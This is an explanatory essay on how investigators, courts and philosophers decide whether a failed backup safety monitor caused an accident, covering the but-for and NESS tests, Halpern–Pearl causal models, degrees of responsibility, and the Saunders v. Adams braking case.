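# When a backup safety monitor fails: deciding whether it caused the accident

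## What it means for a backup monitor to cause an accident

Aircraft, fuel depots, cars and other dangerous systems usually have more than one safeguard against the same danger, which engineers call redundancy. One is often a secondary monitor, which is a device, program or person meant to detect danger if the main protection misses it. After an accident, investigators quite often find that the secondary monitor was not working, or that someone had switched it off or ignored it. They then have to decide whether that failure helped to cause the accident or was a defect that just happened to be present. Developers of AI systems, who may use several monitors on one system, have to make the same decision when the system does damage.

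Deciding whether a failed monitor caused an accident is difficult because the monitor was seldom the only protection. There was often also an independent check, which can detect or stop the danger without relying on the monitor, such as a second alarm with its own sensor. If this check had been working and sufficient by itself, it would have prevented the accident. Since the accident happened, either the check did not cover this danger, its warning came too late, or nobody acted on it. An investigator who writes only that "the other system was working" has not explained why the accident still happened.

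### Three senses of "working"

A monitor can be "working" in at least three senses. It may function, meaning that it has power and would pass a bench test. It may give a signal when the danger arises, which even a functioning monitor will not do if it cannot sense that kind of danger. And its signal may lead to action in time. This third sense depends on what can be called the response link, the step from a warning to an action, by a person or a machine, that would stop the harm.

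A backup alarm can work and still sound too late to prevent an accident. In an invented example, a fuel tank is filling from a pipeline, and the level rises by one per cent of the tank's height each minute. A lower alarm sounds at 90 per cent and an upper alarm at 95 per cent. They have separate sensors but ring in the same control room, where a single operator is on duty. The operator needs six minutes to walk to the inlet valve and close it. The lower alarm leaves ten minutes before the fuel reaches the rim, which is enough, but the upper alarm leaves only five. If the operator sets out only when the upper alarm sounds, the tank overflows a minute before the valve shuts.

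The two alarms also rely on the same operator to respond. They provide two layers of detection, but neither provides any protection if the operator is asleep.

### The but-for test

The usual starting point for deciding whether a failure caused harm is the but-for test, under which the failure is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American tort and criminal law. The US Supreme Court described the method in an employment case, *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

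In the tank example, the but-for test changes only the dead lower alarm. In one version, the upper alarm rang at 95 per cent, and the operator set off at once but arrived too late. If the lower alarm had worked, the operator would have set off at 90 per cent, the valve would have closed at 96, and the fuel would have stayed in the tank. The lower alarm's failure was therefore a but-for cause. In a second version, the operator heard the upper alarm, took it for a false alarm and stayed at the desk, and would have treated the lower alarm in the same way. A working lower alarm would have made no difference, so its failure was not a but-for cause.

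The alarm did not work in either version. The versions differ in what the operator would have done if it had, which no recorder captures. The comparison must hold fixed how this operator, on this shift, tended to respond to warnings, rather than just the fact that the operator did nothing, because an earlier or louder warning might have had a different effect. *Causal Analysis*, a chapter from a book on incident reporting, notes that this sort of counterfactual reasoning becomes difficult to apply when the suspected cause is the failure of a barrier. This is probably because the answer depends on what would have happened after the barrier held.

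More than one failure can pass the but-for test. In the version with the prompt operator, whoever set the upper alarm at 95 per cent instead of 93 also made a difference to the outcome. The Supreme Court gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, where each lapse can be a but-for cause. *Causal Analysis* makes the same point about a pipeline explosion at Allentown. Excess flow valves might have prevented it, and so might proper excavation, but the test does not make either failure the primary cause.

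A "no" does not always settle the matter either. In overdetermination, two or more failures were each enough to cause the harm, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Suppose the lower alarm was dead and the inlet valve had also seized. If only the alarm were repaired, the operator would arrive in time but be unable to turn the valve. If only the valve were freed, the operator would still hear only the upper alarm and arrive too late. Under the test, neither failure counts as a cause, even though each was enough for the spill. In pre-emption, one factor brings about the result before another that would have done so can act. If a crane splits the tank when it is 92 per cent full, the crane caused the spill, even though the tank would have overflowed a few minutes later anyway.

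A dead monitor is also an odd sort of cause because it does nothing. It is an omission, the absence of something that would have prevented the harm, and the law treats omissions more leniently than acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two people each do something sufficient by itself for the harm, courts hold both liable, but when two people each fail to prevent it and either failure was enough, courts mostly hold neither liable. The entry also treats pre-emption between omissions as conceptually impossible, presumably because an absence starts no process that could produce the harm before another does. The seized valve and the dead alarm are what this report calls a double omission, in which two safeguards are missing and both were needed to stop the harm. Some lawyers prefer another test for these cases, the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was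 a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

Why the monitor wasn't working can also matter. A technician who pulls the alarm's fuse does more than fail to prevent an overflow. The act resembles stopping a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer, which courts often regard as causing the drowning. But if the valve had also seized, most courts would not hold the technician responsible, just as they would not for a plain omission.

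### Four patterns

Cases in which the secondary monitor was dead can be sorted by what the other protection was doing at the time.

| Pattern | In the tank | Was the dead monitor a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Another check gave the same warning and people ignored it | Two alarms at 90 per cent; one rings and the operator stays put | Usually no |
| The other check failed too | Both alarms are dead, or one alarm is dead and the valve has seized | Yes if either safeguard alone would have been enough; no if stopping the harm needed both |
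| The dead monitor would have warned earlier, differently or someone else | The lower alarm is dead and the upper one rings too late | Yes, if the difference would have led to action in time |
| One fault disabled both | Both alarms lose a shared power supply | The shared fault was; the monitor was only if it could have run without that supply |

The "usually" in the top row is based on the assumption that an operator who ignored one warning would also have ignored a second copy of it. That depends on why the operator did not respond. An operator who was asleep or out of the room would have missed a second bell as easily as the first. But an operator who suspected a faulty sensor would have lost that reason for doubt if a second alarm, from a separate sensor, had rung at the same level. So the investigator needs evidence of why the operator did not respond, as well as the alarm log.

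If the other check failed too, the but-for test depends on whether either safeguard could have prevented the accident without the other. When two alarms fail but the operator is attentive and the valve works, either alarm would have prevented the tank from overflowing, so each failure passes the test. When an alarm and the valve both fail, neither failure passes, because preventing the overflow required both to work and repairing only one would not have been enough.

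The case for calling a failed backup monitor a cause of the accident is strongest when the monitor would have added something the working check did not, such as more time, a more specific message, or an alert to someone in another room who was not already busy. The addition must also have been enough to change the outcome. If an operator needed six minutes to respond and had three, two extra minutes would not have prevented the accident.

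Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault or blind spot defeats several protections at once. Suppose each of two alarms fails on its own in one emergency out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail together once in ten thousand emergencies. If the alarms also share a power supply that fails once in a thousand emergencies, both fail about eleven times in ten thousand, and the supply causes ten of those eleven failures. Fitting a new alarm on the same supply would not prevent those ten, so blaming "the dead alarm" for one of them would send the repair crew to the wrong component.

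### Prevention, repair and liability

Investigators, engineers and courts can agree on every fact about the tank and still disagree about whether the failed alarm was a cause, because they need the answer for different purposes.

International aviation rules make preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and exclude blame and liability. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) cites these rules and normally avoids the word "cause" for that reason. It refers instead to contributing factors, which it identifies with a form of the but-for test: without the factor, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. The ATSB defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66 per cent. For years after 1983, its predecessor applied a stricter standard and listed only "significant factors", which its investigators generally took to require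 a certain or near-certain connection with the accident. They listed technical faults and pilots' actions, but rarely the failings of organisations.

The ATSB's threshold is higher than that of a civil court, which needs only to find a thing more likely than not. If there was a 60 per cent chance that a working lower alarm would have prevented the overflow, a court could call the alarm's failure a cause, but the ATSB could not call it a contributing factor. For factors further back in the chain of events, the ATSB may accept one that a court would reject. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that its investigators judge each link in the chain separately, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge each factor against the accident itself. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that proper maintenance would have kept the alarm working, and a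 70 per cent chance that a working alarm would then have prevented the overflow. Both probabilities are above the ATSB's threshold, so the poor maintenance counts as a contributing factor. But the chance that proper maintenance would have prevented the overflow is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, which is just below the court's threshold.

Figures like these deserve some suspicion. After an inquest into a 2005 air crash near Lockhart River, the Queensland State Coroner praised the bureau's attempt at a scientific method but objected that such calibration may not apply to unpredictable human behaviour. That objection is relevant to the tank, where the doubtful link is whether a person decides to get up from a desk.

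A monitor that fails the causal test may still be dangerous. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines an "other factor that increased risk" as one that did not qualify as contributing but was important enough to report. Some factors get this label because they probably had no influence on the accident, and others because the evidence could not settle whether they did, so the label does not rule out a causal role. The ATSB gives the example of a crew that takes off in a 25-knot crosswind when the operator's limit is 20, and hits objects that maintenance workers have left on the runway. The collision would not have happened if the crew had obeyed the limit, so the decision to take off passes a literal but-for test. But the ATSB does not call it a contributing factor, because the wind had no meaningful relationship to the collision. The decision was still hazardous, because the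 crosswind could cause an accident if another crew did the same.

Engineers reach a similar conclusion when they consider what needs repair. They use fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. From these they extract minimal cut sets, the combinations in which removing any one event prevents the accident. For a filling tank with two alarms, each of which sounds in time when it works, the sets include "the operator does not respond", "the valve has seized" and "both alarms are dead". Suppose one alarm was dead and the operator ignored the other. The accident came about through the first set, which does not include the dead alarm. But the dead alarm was already half of the third set, so if the second alarm also fails, the tank will overflow however diligent the operator is.

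*Causal Analysis* distinguishes the causal factors of a single incident from root causes, which could threaten the safety of future systems, and recommends directing short-term resources to the root cause first. The root cause may not be a monitor. The chapter describes how the management of the London Underground regarded fires as inevitable and trained staff to detect and respond to them, while the detritus that fed the fires kept building up. Minor fires continued until the disaster at King's Cross.

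Courts have to decide who pays, and US law separates that decision from the investigators' findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, ends a case with a formal finding of probable cause. Its proceedings have no adverse parties, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation* their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The U.S. Code bars any part of a Board accident report from being used in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in the report.

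The bar covers conclusions more than facts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) distinguishes the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Board employees may testify to what they found but may not give expert opinions. The regulation's two main reasons are that Congress wanted to keep the Board out of private lawsuits and that the Board should not unduly influence litigation. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. If the tank had been an aircraft, its owner could show a jury when each alarm rang and which one was silent. Whether a working alarm would have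 changed the outcome is a matter of opinion, so the owner would need an expert who had reached that opinion without the Board's help.

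## The catcher and the wall, a thought experiment about backup protection

Philosophers have studied backup protection through an invented case about a ball and a window. Someone hits a ball towards a house, and a fielder catches it. Between the fielder and a window in the ball's path stands a high, thick wall. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking? Michael McDermott raised the case in *Redundant Causation* (1995), and David Lewis, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), thought that a sensible person could answer either way. One can reason that the fielder and the wall between them protected the window, and that the wall did nothing because the ball never reached it, so the fielder gets the credit. Or one can reason that the window was never in danger, because the wall would have stopped the ball if the fielder had missed it.

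The but-for test supports the second answer, since the window would have survived without the catch. The test gives the same result if the wall is replaced by a backup fielder who would catch anything the front one missed, but people are then readier to say that the front fielder saved the window. Ned Hall, another philosopher, similarly credits the first defender in a military version that Lewis retells. Two fighter pilots, Billy and Hillary, escort a bomber. Billy shoots down an enemy interceptor, and Hillary would have done so if Billy had failed. Hall still counts Billy's shot as a cause of the bombing that followed, because Hillary's presence "merely adds an alternative that plays no active role."

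John Collins's "Preemptive Prevention" (2000) explains the shift by how far-fetched it is that the backup would have failed. Fielders drop catches, so it is easy to imagine the ball getting past the backup fielder, but much harder to imagine it getting through a sturdy wall. Philosophers usually work out what would have happened by considering the possible situation most similar to the real one. *Counterfactuals and Causation*, by Collins, Hall and Paul, describes this approach in detail. In the most similar situation without the catch, the backup stops the ball whether it is a fielder or a wall, so the but-for test gives the same result in both cases. Collins also considers situations a little further from reality. The window's safety did not depend on the catch, but it would have if the backup had failed. For Collins, that can be enough to say the catch protected the window, provided the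 failure is not too far-fetched.

Hall's reasoning is an objection to this. If an idle backup makes no difference to the verdict, the catch should get the credit in both cases, because the ball never touched the wall or the backup fielder. Lewis put Collins's idea into his own theory, in which one event causes another if small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. He thought nothing fixes which changes are too far-fetched to consider, so whether someone credits the catch may depend on whether they are in a mood to consider a ball hit hard enough to break the wall.

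That flexibility is awkward because two investigators could agree on all the facts and write opposite findings. Backups also vary in how likely they are to fail. A fielder who drops one ball in ten is clearly different from a wall, but one who drops one in ten thousand is much closer to it, and safety equipment can have any failure rate in between.

### When the protector fails

In an accident, the protector has failed and the harm has happened. Suppose the front fielder misses the ball. If the wall is there, the window survives and nobody investigates. If the only backup is a second fielder who has wandered off, the window breaks. Each fielder's failure passes the but-for test, because the window would have survived if either had caught the ball.

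A monitor doesn't usually stop anything by itself, so it is more like a lookout who shouts when a ball is coming. Someone who disables a lookout or a monitor contributes to the harm indirectly. Philosophers call this double prevention, in which one thing prevents another from preventing an outcome. Billy's shot is an example, because it prevented the interceptor from preventing the bombing. Stephen Mumford discusses an example closer to a failed monitor, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson. A sprinkler system corrodes and can no longer spray water, a small fire starts, and the building burns down.

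Philosophers dispute whether the corrosion was a cause because nothing passes from the corroded pipes to the fire. Some take causation to be a physical process, like the flight of a rock to the bottle it breaks. As *The metaphysics of causal models* points out, such theories struggle with a sentence like "The driver's failure to brake caused the accident", in which the supposed cause is an absence. On a related view, causes are powers at work, and double prevention is not causation. On this view, the fire had the power to burn the building, and the sprinkler merely failed to interfere.

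Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" covers two different relations. One is dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and the other is production, where the cause helps to generate the effect. The building's destruction depended on the corrosion, but the corrosion did not produce the fire. Dependence is the relation that matters for preventing the next fire, because a repaired sprinkler would put the fire out regardless of whether its earlier failure is called a cause.

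Lewis agreed that an absence is not a thing, but he thought an effect could still depend on the fact that something was missing. The difficulty is that effects depend on far too many absences. He observed that the absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping people alive right now. A cyclist who rode past the overflowing fuel tank could have climbed the fence and shut the valve, so the cyclist's failure to do that also passes the but-for test. Lewis accepted such results as true but seldom worth mentioning. He noted that Helen Beebee instead rejected causation by absences.

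In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) counts stopping a protector as causation if it is already preventing the harm, but not if it is disabled before it has begun to prevent anything. On this view, a technician who pulls an alarm's fuse a week before the tank overflows seems not to have caused the overflow, although courts often treat stopping a rescuer as causing the death.

People can also be lenient when judging someone who disables a safeguard. Henne and O'Neill (2022) describe a case in which Mike knocks a beer bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter accidentally bumps into Jack. Both philosophers and non-philosophers tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not, even though the beer would not have spilled without Peter's bump. An investigator who relied on this intuition might blame whatever started the danger and overlook the person who disabled the safeguard.

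### Causes as equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 to make such judgements explicit. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The analyst describes an event with variables, which in simple cases take the value 1 or 0, and writes equations showing how some depend on others. To see what would have happened if a variable had been different, the analyst sets it to the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

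Under the 2015 definition, a fact or group of facts is a cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the harm all actually occurred.
2. Changing the facts in the group removes the harm, possibly while the analyst holds some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller group meets the first two conditions.

When a cause is a group of several facts, each of them is "part of a cause".

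The but-for test is the special case in which the analyst changes one fact and holds nothing else fixed. Holding other facts fixed deals with pre-emption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make Billy's throw a cause.

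The same reasoning applies to the catch. The wall did not stop the ball. If we hold that fixed and remove the catch, the window breaks, so the catch was a cause of the window's survival. Replacing the wall with a backup fielder does not change the calculation. The definition therefore supports Hall's view, but it does not explain why people judge the two cases differently.

### Two monitors and no response

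The same method works for an accident with one dead monitor. Let M1 and M2 each be 1 if that monitor raises an alarm, and let Response be 1 if someone is ready to act on an alarm in time. Either alarm is enough, but someone has to act:

Harm = NOT((M1 OR M2) AND Response)

In the accident, M1 worked, M2 was dead and nobody responded.

| What changes | M1 | M2 | Response | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
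| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M2 works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone responds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M2 works and someone responds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The missing response was a cause, because changing it alone removes the harm. M2's failure was not a cause, because the harm remains when M2 works, whichever other variables the analyst holds at their actual values. It was not part of a joint cause with the missing response either. Changing both removes the harm, but so does changing the response alone, so the pair fails the third condition.

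This result depends on M1 having worked. If M1 had also failed, and nobody would have acted on an alarm, a working M2 alone would not have changed the outcome. Neither would a ready operator alone, because there would have been no alarm to act on. M2's failure and the lack of a response would then have been a joint cause.

The equation also leaves out any effect of M2 on the response. Suppose instead that this operator distrusts a single alarm and acts only when both ring, so that Response = M1 AND M2. A working M2 would then have prompted a response and prevented the harm, so M2's failure is a but-for cause. As with the tank alarms, which equation is right depends on why the operator did not respond.

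### Two missing safeguards

A double omission, in which both missing safeguards were needed, requires a different equation. Let B be 1 if a car's brakes work and D be 1 if the driver presses the pedal in time, a pattern that also appears in the American case of Saunders v. Adams (1928). The car stops only if both are 1:

Harm = NOT(B AND D)

In the accident, B (the brakes) and D (the driver) were both 0. Changing only one of them to 1 leaves B AND D at 0, so the crash still happens. The crash is avoided only if both change, so neither failure passes the but-for test, and holding the other at its actual value doesn't help. The two failures together are a cause, and each is only part of it.

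Halpern's example with this structure is a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start the blaze. Each is a full cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, because the analyst may suppose that the other never happened. Halpern does not treat the change of label as large, since what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the 2015 definition.

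The but-for test gives the same "no" for the dead monitor and the bad brakes, but the equations for the two cases differ. If someone responds to M1, repairing M2 adds nothing, whereas if the driver presses the pedal, the brakes still need repair. The NESS test also separates the two cases. The bad brakes were sufficient for the crash by themselves, but M2's failure was not a necessary part of any set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

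### How much a failure mattered

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the yes-or-no definition of a cause to a degree of responsibility. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0, and a cause has a degree of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause alone would decide the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

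In the accident with two monitors, the missing response has a degree of responsibility of 1 and M2's failure has 0. In the car, the bad brakes and the driver's failure each have 1/2, because one other thing would have to change before either became decisive. Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has a degree of 1, so these figures are not shares of the responsibility. Halpern stresses in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they do not behave like probabilities either. A degree of 1/2 for the brakes does not mean that good brakes had an even chance of preventing the crash. The probability of necessity measures that chance.

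The degree also depends on which changes the analyst allows. Suppose one person controls 8 of the 11 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If the 8 votes must stay together, the person with 3 can never decide the election and has a degree of 0. If the 8 votes can split 4–4, the other 3 can decide the election, and the degree rises to 1/2.

Responsibility assumes that the analyst knows all the relevant facts, but people often have to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what that person believes. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have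 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a technician leaves a monitor switched off, believing there is a one in ten chance that it will prove decisive and that it will otherwise make no difference, the technician's degree of blame is 1/10. It stays at 1/10 even if investigators later conclude that the monitor had no bearing on the accident.

Halpern suggests using blame when his 2015 definition of causation and the law disagree. In his example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under his definition only the larger polluter is a cause, but the law would typically call the smaller one a contributing cause too. The smaller company can still deserve some blame, because it did not know how much the other would dump.

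### What counts as normal

None of this explains why people would fault the technician and not the passing cyclist. Halpern argued in 2008 that causal judgement involves more than equations, partly because two cases can have the same equations and still seem different. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. People readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most would not say the antidote saved the drinker.

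In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock address this by ranking situations by how normal they are. To show that something was a cause, an analyst has to describe a situation in which the outcome depends on it. The cause gets more weight when that situation is more normal, and situations less normal than what really happened are set aside. For the antidote, the analyst has to imagine a poisoned drink, which is less normal than an unpoisoned one. For the cyclist, the analyst has to imagine a stranger climbing a fence to close a valve, which is also abnormal. For a dead alarm, the analyst only has to imagine a working one, which is normal because the plant was supposed to have it.

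The ranking also makes Collins's explanation more systematic. The catch makes a difference only if the backup fails too, and a fielder dropping the ball is much more normal than a ball going through a wall. The catch therefore ranks higher as a cause when the backup is a fielder than when it is a wall.

"Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. If operators silence a troublesome alarm every night, doing so is usual but may still break the rules. An investigator who goes by what usually happens will give the silenced alarm less weight than one who goes by the rules. Halpern and Hitchcock regard this as an advantage of their approach, because it explains how people can agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause. But it also lets views about how people ought to behave affect the causal finding, which is a problem for investigators who want to keep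 causation separate from blame.

### Choosing the variables

Critics have shown that the verdict can change when the analyst describes the same events with different variables. In an example Halpern credits to Jonathan Livengood, a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate who receives no votes. The 2015 definition avoids this result, but its verdicts still depend on the choice of variables.

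In the example of the car with bad brakes, adding one variable changes what counts as a cause. Suppose the analyst adds a variable for "the driver presses the pedal and the brakes fail". The car then crashes if the driver does not press the pedal or if the new variable is 1, which is logically equivalent to the original equation. In the accident, the new variable was 0 because nobody pressed the pedal. If it stays at 0 and the driver brakes, there is no crash. The driver's failure to brake is therefore now a full cause, and the bad brakes are not part of any cause.

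Another analyst could instead add a variable for "the brakes work and the driver does not use them". The car then crashes if the brakes are bad or if this variable is 1. This variable was also 0 in the accident, because the brakes did not work. If it stays at 0 and the brakes are good, the car does not crash, so the bad brakes are a full cause and the driver's failure no longer counts as one. Lawyers for the driver and for the garage could each choose the variable that cleared their client without misstating a fact.

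Halpern makes a similar change to the forest-fire example and calls the result a feature of his definition. In his view, an analyst who adds a variable for how the fire came about has decided that the difference matters. That view is reasonable if the analyst's purpose is clear, but it doesn't help when the parties disagree about which differences matter.

Considering what is normal can rule out some of these descriptions. To blame only the driver, the analyst has to imagine someone pressing the pedal of a car with bad brakes without the brakes failing. Blaming only the brakes requires imagining a driver who doesn't use good brakes, without that counting as a failure to use them. Halpern rejects a comparable description of a railway junction because it requires a train to stay off the left-hand track even though the switch sends it there. Suzy and Billy's case is different because an accurate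 thrower can still miss. If the analyst rejects both additions to the car's equation for Halpern's reason, the original verdict remains, and the bad brakes and the driver's failure are each part of one joint cause.

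## Bad brakes and a driver who did not brake (Saunders v. Adams, 1928)

The example of the car with bad brakes comes from *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1928. Nobody in that case had established that the brakes were bad, but legal scholars have for decades discussed a simplified version in which they were. In this version, a company rents out a car whose brakes do not work, and the driver hits a pedestrian without touching the brake pedal. The court clears the company because the car would have hit the pedestrian even with good brakes.

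### What the court decided

Saunders System rented a car to Bertie Green, who ran into a woman named Adams. She sued the company for negligently renting out a car with defective brakes, and the company appealed after losing at trial. It argued that it owed her no duty, because it had no contract with her and a car is not dangerous in itself. The court agreed that a car in good repair is not dangerous in itself, but thought that one with bad brakes on a public street endangers everyone near it. A company that expects its customers to drive on public roads must therefore take reasonable care to inspect its cars, which means making the simple checks that a sensible person would make, but it does not have to guarantee them.

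The evidence about the brakes conflicted, and the court could not say it favoured Adams. There was also evidence that Green drove fast across a crowded crossing and never tried to brake. The trial judge had refused the company's request to give the jury two instructions based on that evidence, charges 7 and 9. The Supreme Court held that both charges stated the law correctly and that the judge's other instructions did not clearly cover them. On 12 April 1928 it reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

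The opinion does not reproduce the two charges, so there is some doubt about the rule it approved. It describes evidence that Adams was hurt because Green did not use the brakes, and "not by reason of any defect" in them. This could describe a car with good brakes or one with bad brakes that the driver never tried. If the brakes were good, the company already had a complete defence and hardly needed a charge about the driver. The charge would mainly be useful if it cleared the company even when the brakes were bad, so the court probably did accept the rule that the usual version attributes to it. But the charges may only have told the jury to clear the company if Green's conduct was the sole cause. The jury would then still have had to decide whether bad brakes that nobody used could also be a cause.

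### The NESS test

Robertson (2009) describes the but-for test as one in which lawyers imagine the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent and change nothing else. If the brakes were bad, this was a double omission, so correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the accident, and neither passes the test.

Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in 1985 for cases in which the but-for test seems to miss a cause. He built on an idea of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

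Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. One sufficient set contains the first fire, the timber walls and the dry weather, but not the second fire. The walls and the weather would not be sufficient without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause.

Given the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, the driver's failure to brake and the bad brakes were each sufficient for the collision without the other. The test therefore seems to make both failures causes. Wright thought this was wrong, and argued in 1985 that bad brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them. Critics pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since pressing the pedal has an effect only if the brakes work.

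Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, conceded that his explanation had been too brief and added a rule about the order in which things operate. The condition of the brakes matters only after the driver presses the pedal, so if the driver never presses it, faulty brakes have no effect. Wright contrasted this with an example from Hart and Honoré in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither does. Either switch can be turned off first, so both omissions are causes.

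Wright thought that courts had tacitly followed this reasoning for a century. In *Weeks v. McNulty* (1898), a hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died had not looked for one. In *Safeco v. Baker* (1987), a manufacturer sold a fireplace with inadequate instructions, but the carpenter who installed it wrongly had not read them. Both courts held that the missing safeguard was not a cause. Wright also listed *Saunders*, describing the brakes as bad. He made an exception for people who do not try a safeguard because they know it is missing or broken, since the defect then explains why they did not try it.

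### Wright's correction

Wright later reversed his view of which failure comes first. In August 2025, after a Florida jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash, he sent a mailing list a message titled *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (Wright, 2025). He acknowledged that he and others had misdescribed the Alabama case. He also argued that if the brakes were bad, they were a cause of the injury and the driver's failure to brake was not. He wrote that "you cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process," and the bad brakes had already ensured that any attempt to brake would fail.

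The opinion supports the factual half of this correction, since the court did not find that the brakes were bad and then excuse the company. But Wright also says the court held that there was too little evidence to prove a defect. The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused the two charges about the driver, not because of insufficient evidence of a defect. By sending the case back, it left another jury free to find the brakes defective.

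The opinion does not support Wright's new theory and probably contradicts it. If the next jury found that the brakes were bad and that Green never tried to use them, Wright's theory would imply that the company's negligence caused the injury and Green's did not. But the charges, which the court called correct, would have required a verdict for the company if they covered that situation.

The theory also depends on what it means for a process to have failed. Nobody had started to brake Green's car, which lacked both working brakes and a driver who was going to press the pedal. Wright's two positions put these failures in different orders. The failure to press the pedal comes first in the order in which the parts operate, but the brake failure comes first in the order in which the failures happened. The NESS test does not determine which order to use.

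The timing of each failure sometimes helps to decide which one caused an accident. If a brake hose bursts just after the driver's last chance to stop, the burst clearly made no difference. If it burst the day before, pressing the pedal would have done nothing, but a sound hose would not have helped either, because the driver was not going to press the pedal. Either failure alone would have prevented braking, so knowing that the hose burst first does not settle which one caused the accident.

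In *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, the philosopher Enno Fischer uses the fielder and the wall to criticise both of Wright's positions. If the first interruption always gets the credit, the fielder saved the window even with a solid wall behind, which Fischer finds implausible. He thinks bad brakes are more like the wall than like a second fielder, because it is unrealistic to imagine them working. He argues that giving priority to the earlier failure does not help either, because the wall was there before anyone hit the ball, yet people would not say it saved the window when the fielder made the catch.

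His own simple model treats the two failures alike, as the equations for a double omission did. He then considers what evidence could distinguish them. If the driver could have steered around the pedestrian, the driver's inaction was the only cause under Halpern's definition, because the collision depended on it even with bad brakes. If the driver had just discovered that the brakes were bad and for that reason did not press the pedal, the company's failure would help explain the driver's. Looking for evidence of either is more useful to an investigator than arguing about which failure came first.

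### When the facts do not decide

David Fischer, a law professor at the University of Missouri, doubted that facts alone could settle these cases. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) explains that omissions are hard to prove as causes because the court must also guess about events that never happened. Suppose a spark from a steam locomotive starts a fire beside the track. If the complaint is that the railway had not fitted a spark arrester, the court must also decide whether an arrester would have stopped that spark, which is easy if arresters stop 99.9 per cent of sparks but harder if they stop 70 per cent. If the complaint is that the manufacturer never told the railway to fit one, the court must also decide whether the railway would have read the warning and acted on it.

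Two omissions can also create a problem that better evidence does not solve. In one of Fischer's examples, a manufacturer leaves an instruction off a label, the user does not read the label, and a bystander is hurt. Even if the court knows exactly what everyone did and would have done, under the but-for test neither the manufacturer nor the user caused the injury. Fischer says such cases are common but hard to recognise, and that courts can resolve them satisfactorily only by considering policy. For example, a court might hold the manufacturer liable in order to encourage better labels.

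He considered whether courts blame the driver who did not brake because people blame whoever failed last. He rejected this explanation because it did not fit every case. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1990), for example, a federal appeals court let a jury consider a cigarette company's earlier failure to warn about cancer as a cause. Wright replied in 2001 that such cases lack the fixed order of steps found in braking. Wright also objected that policy can determine who should pay but not what caused the harm. If a second fire arrives hours after a first has destroyed a house, no policy can make the second fire a cause of the destruction.

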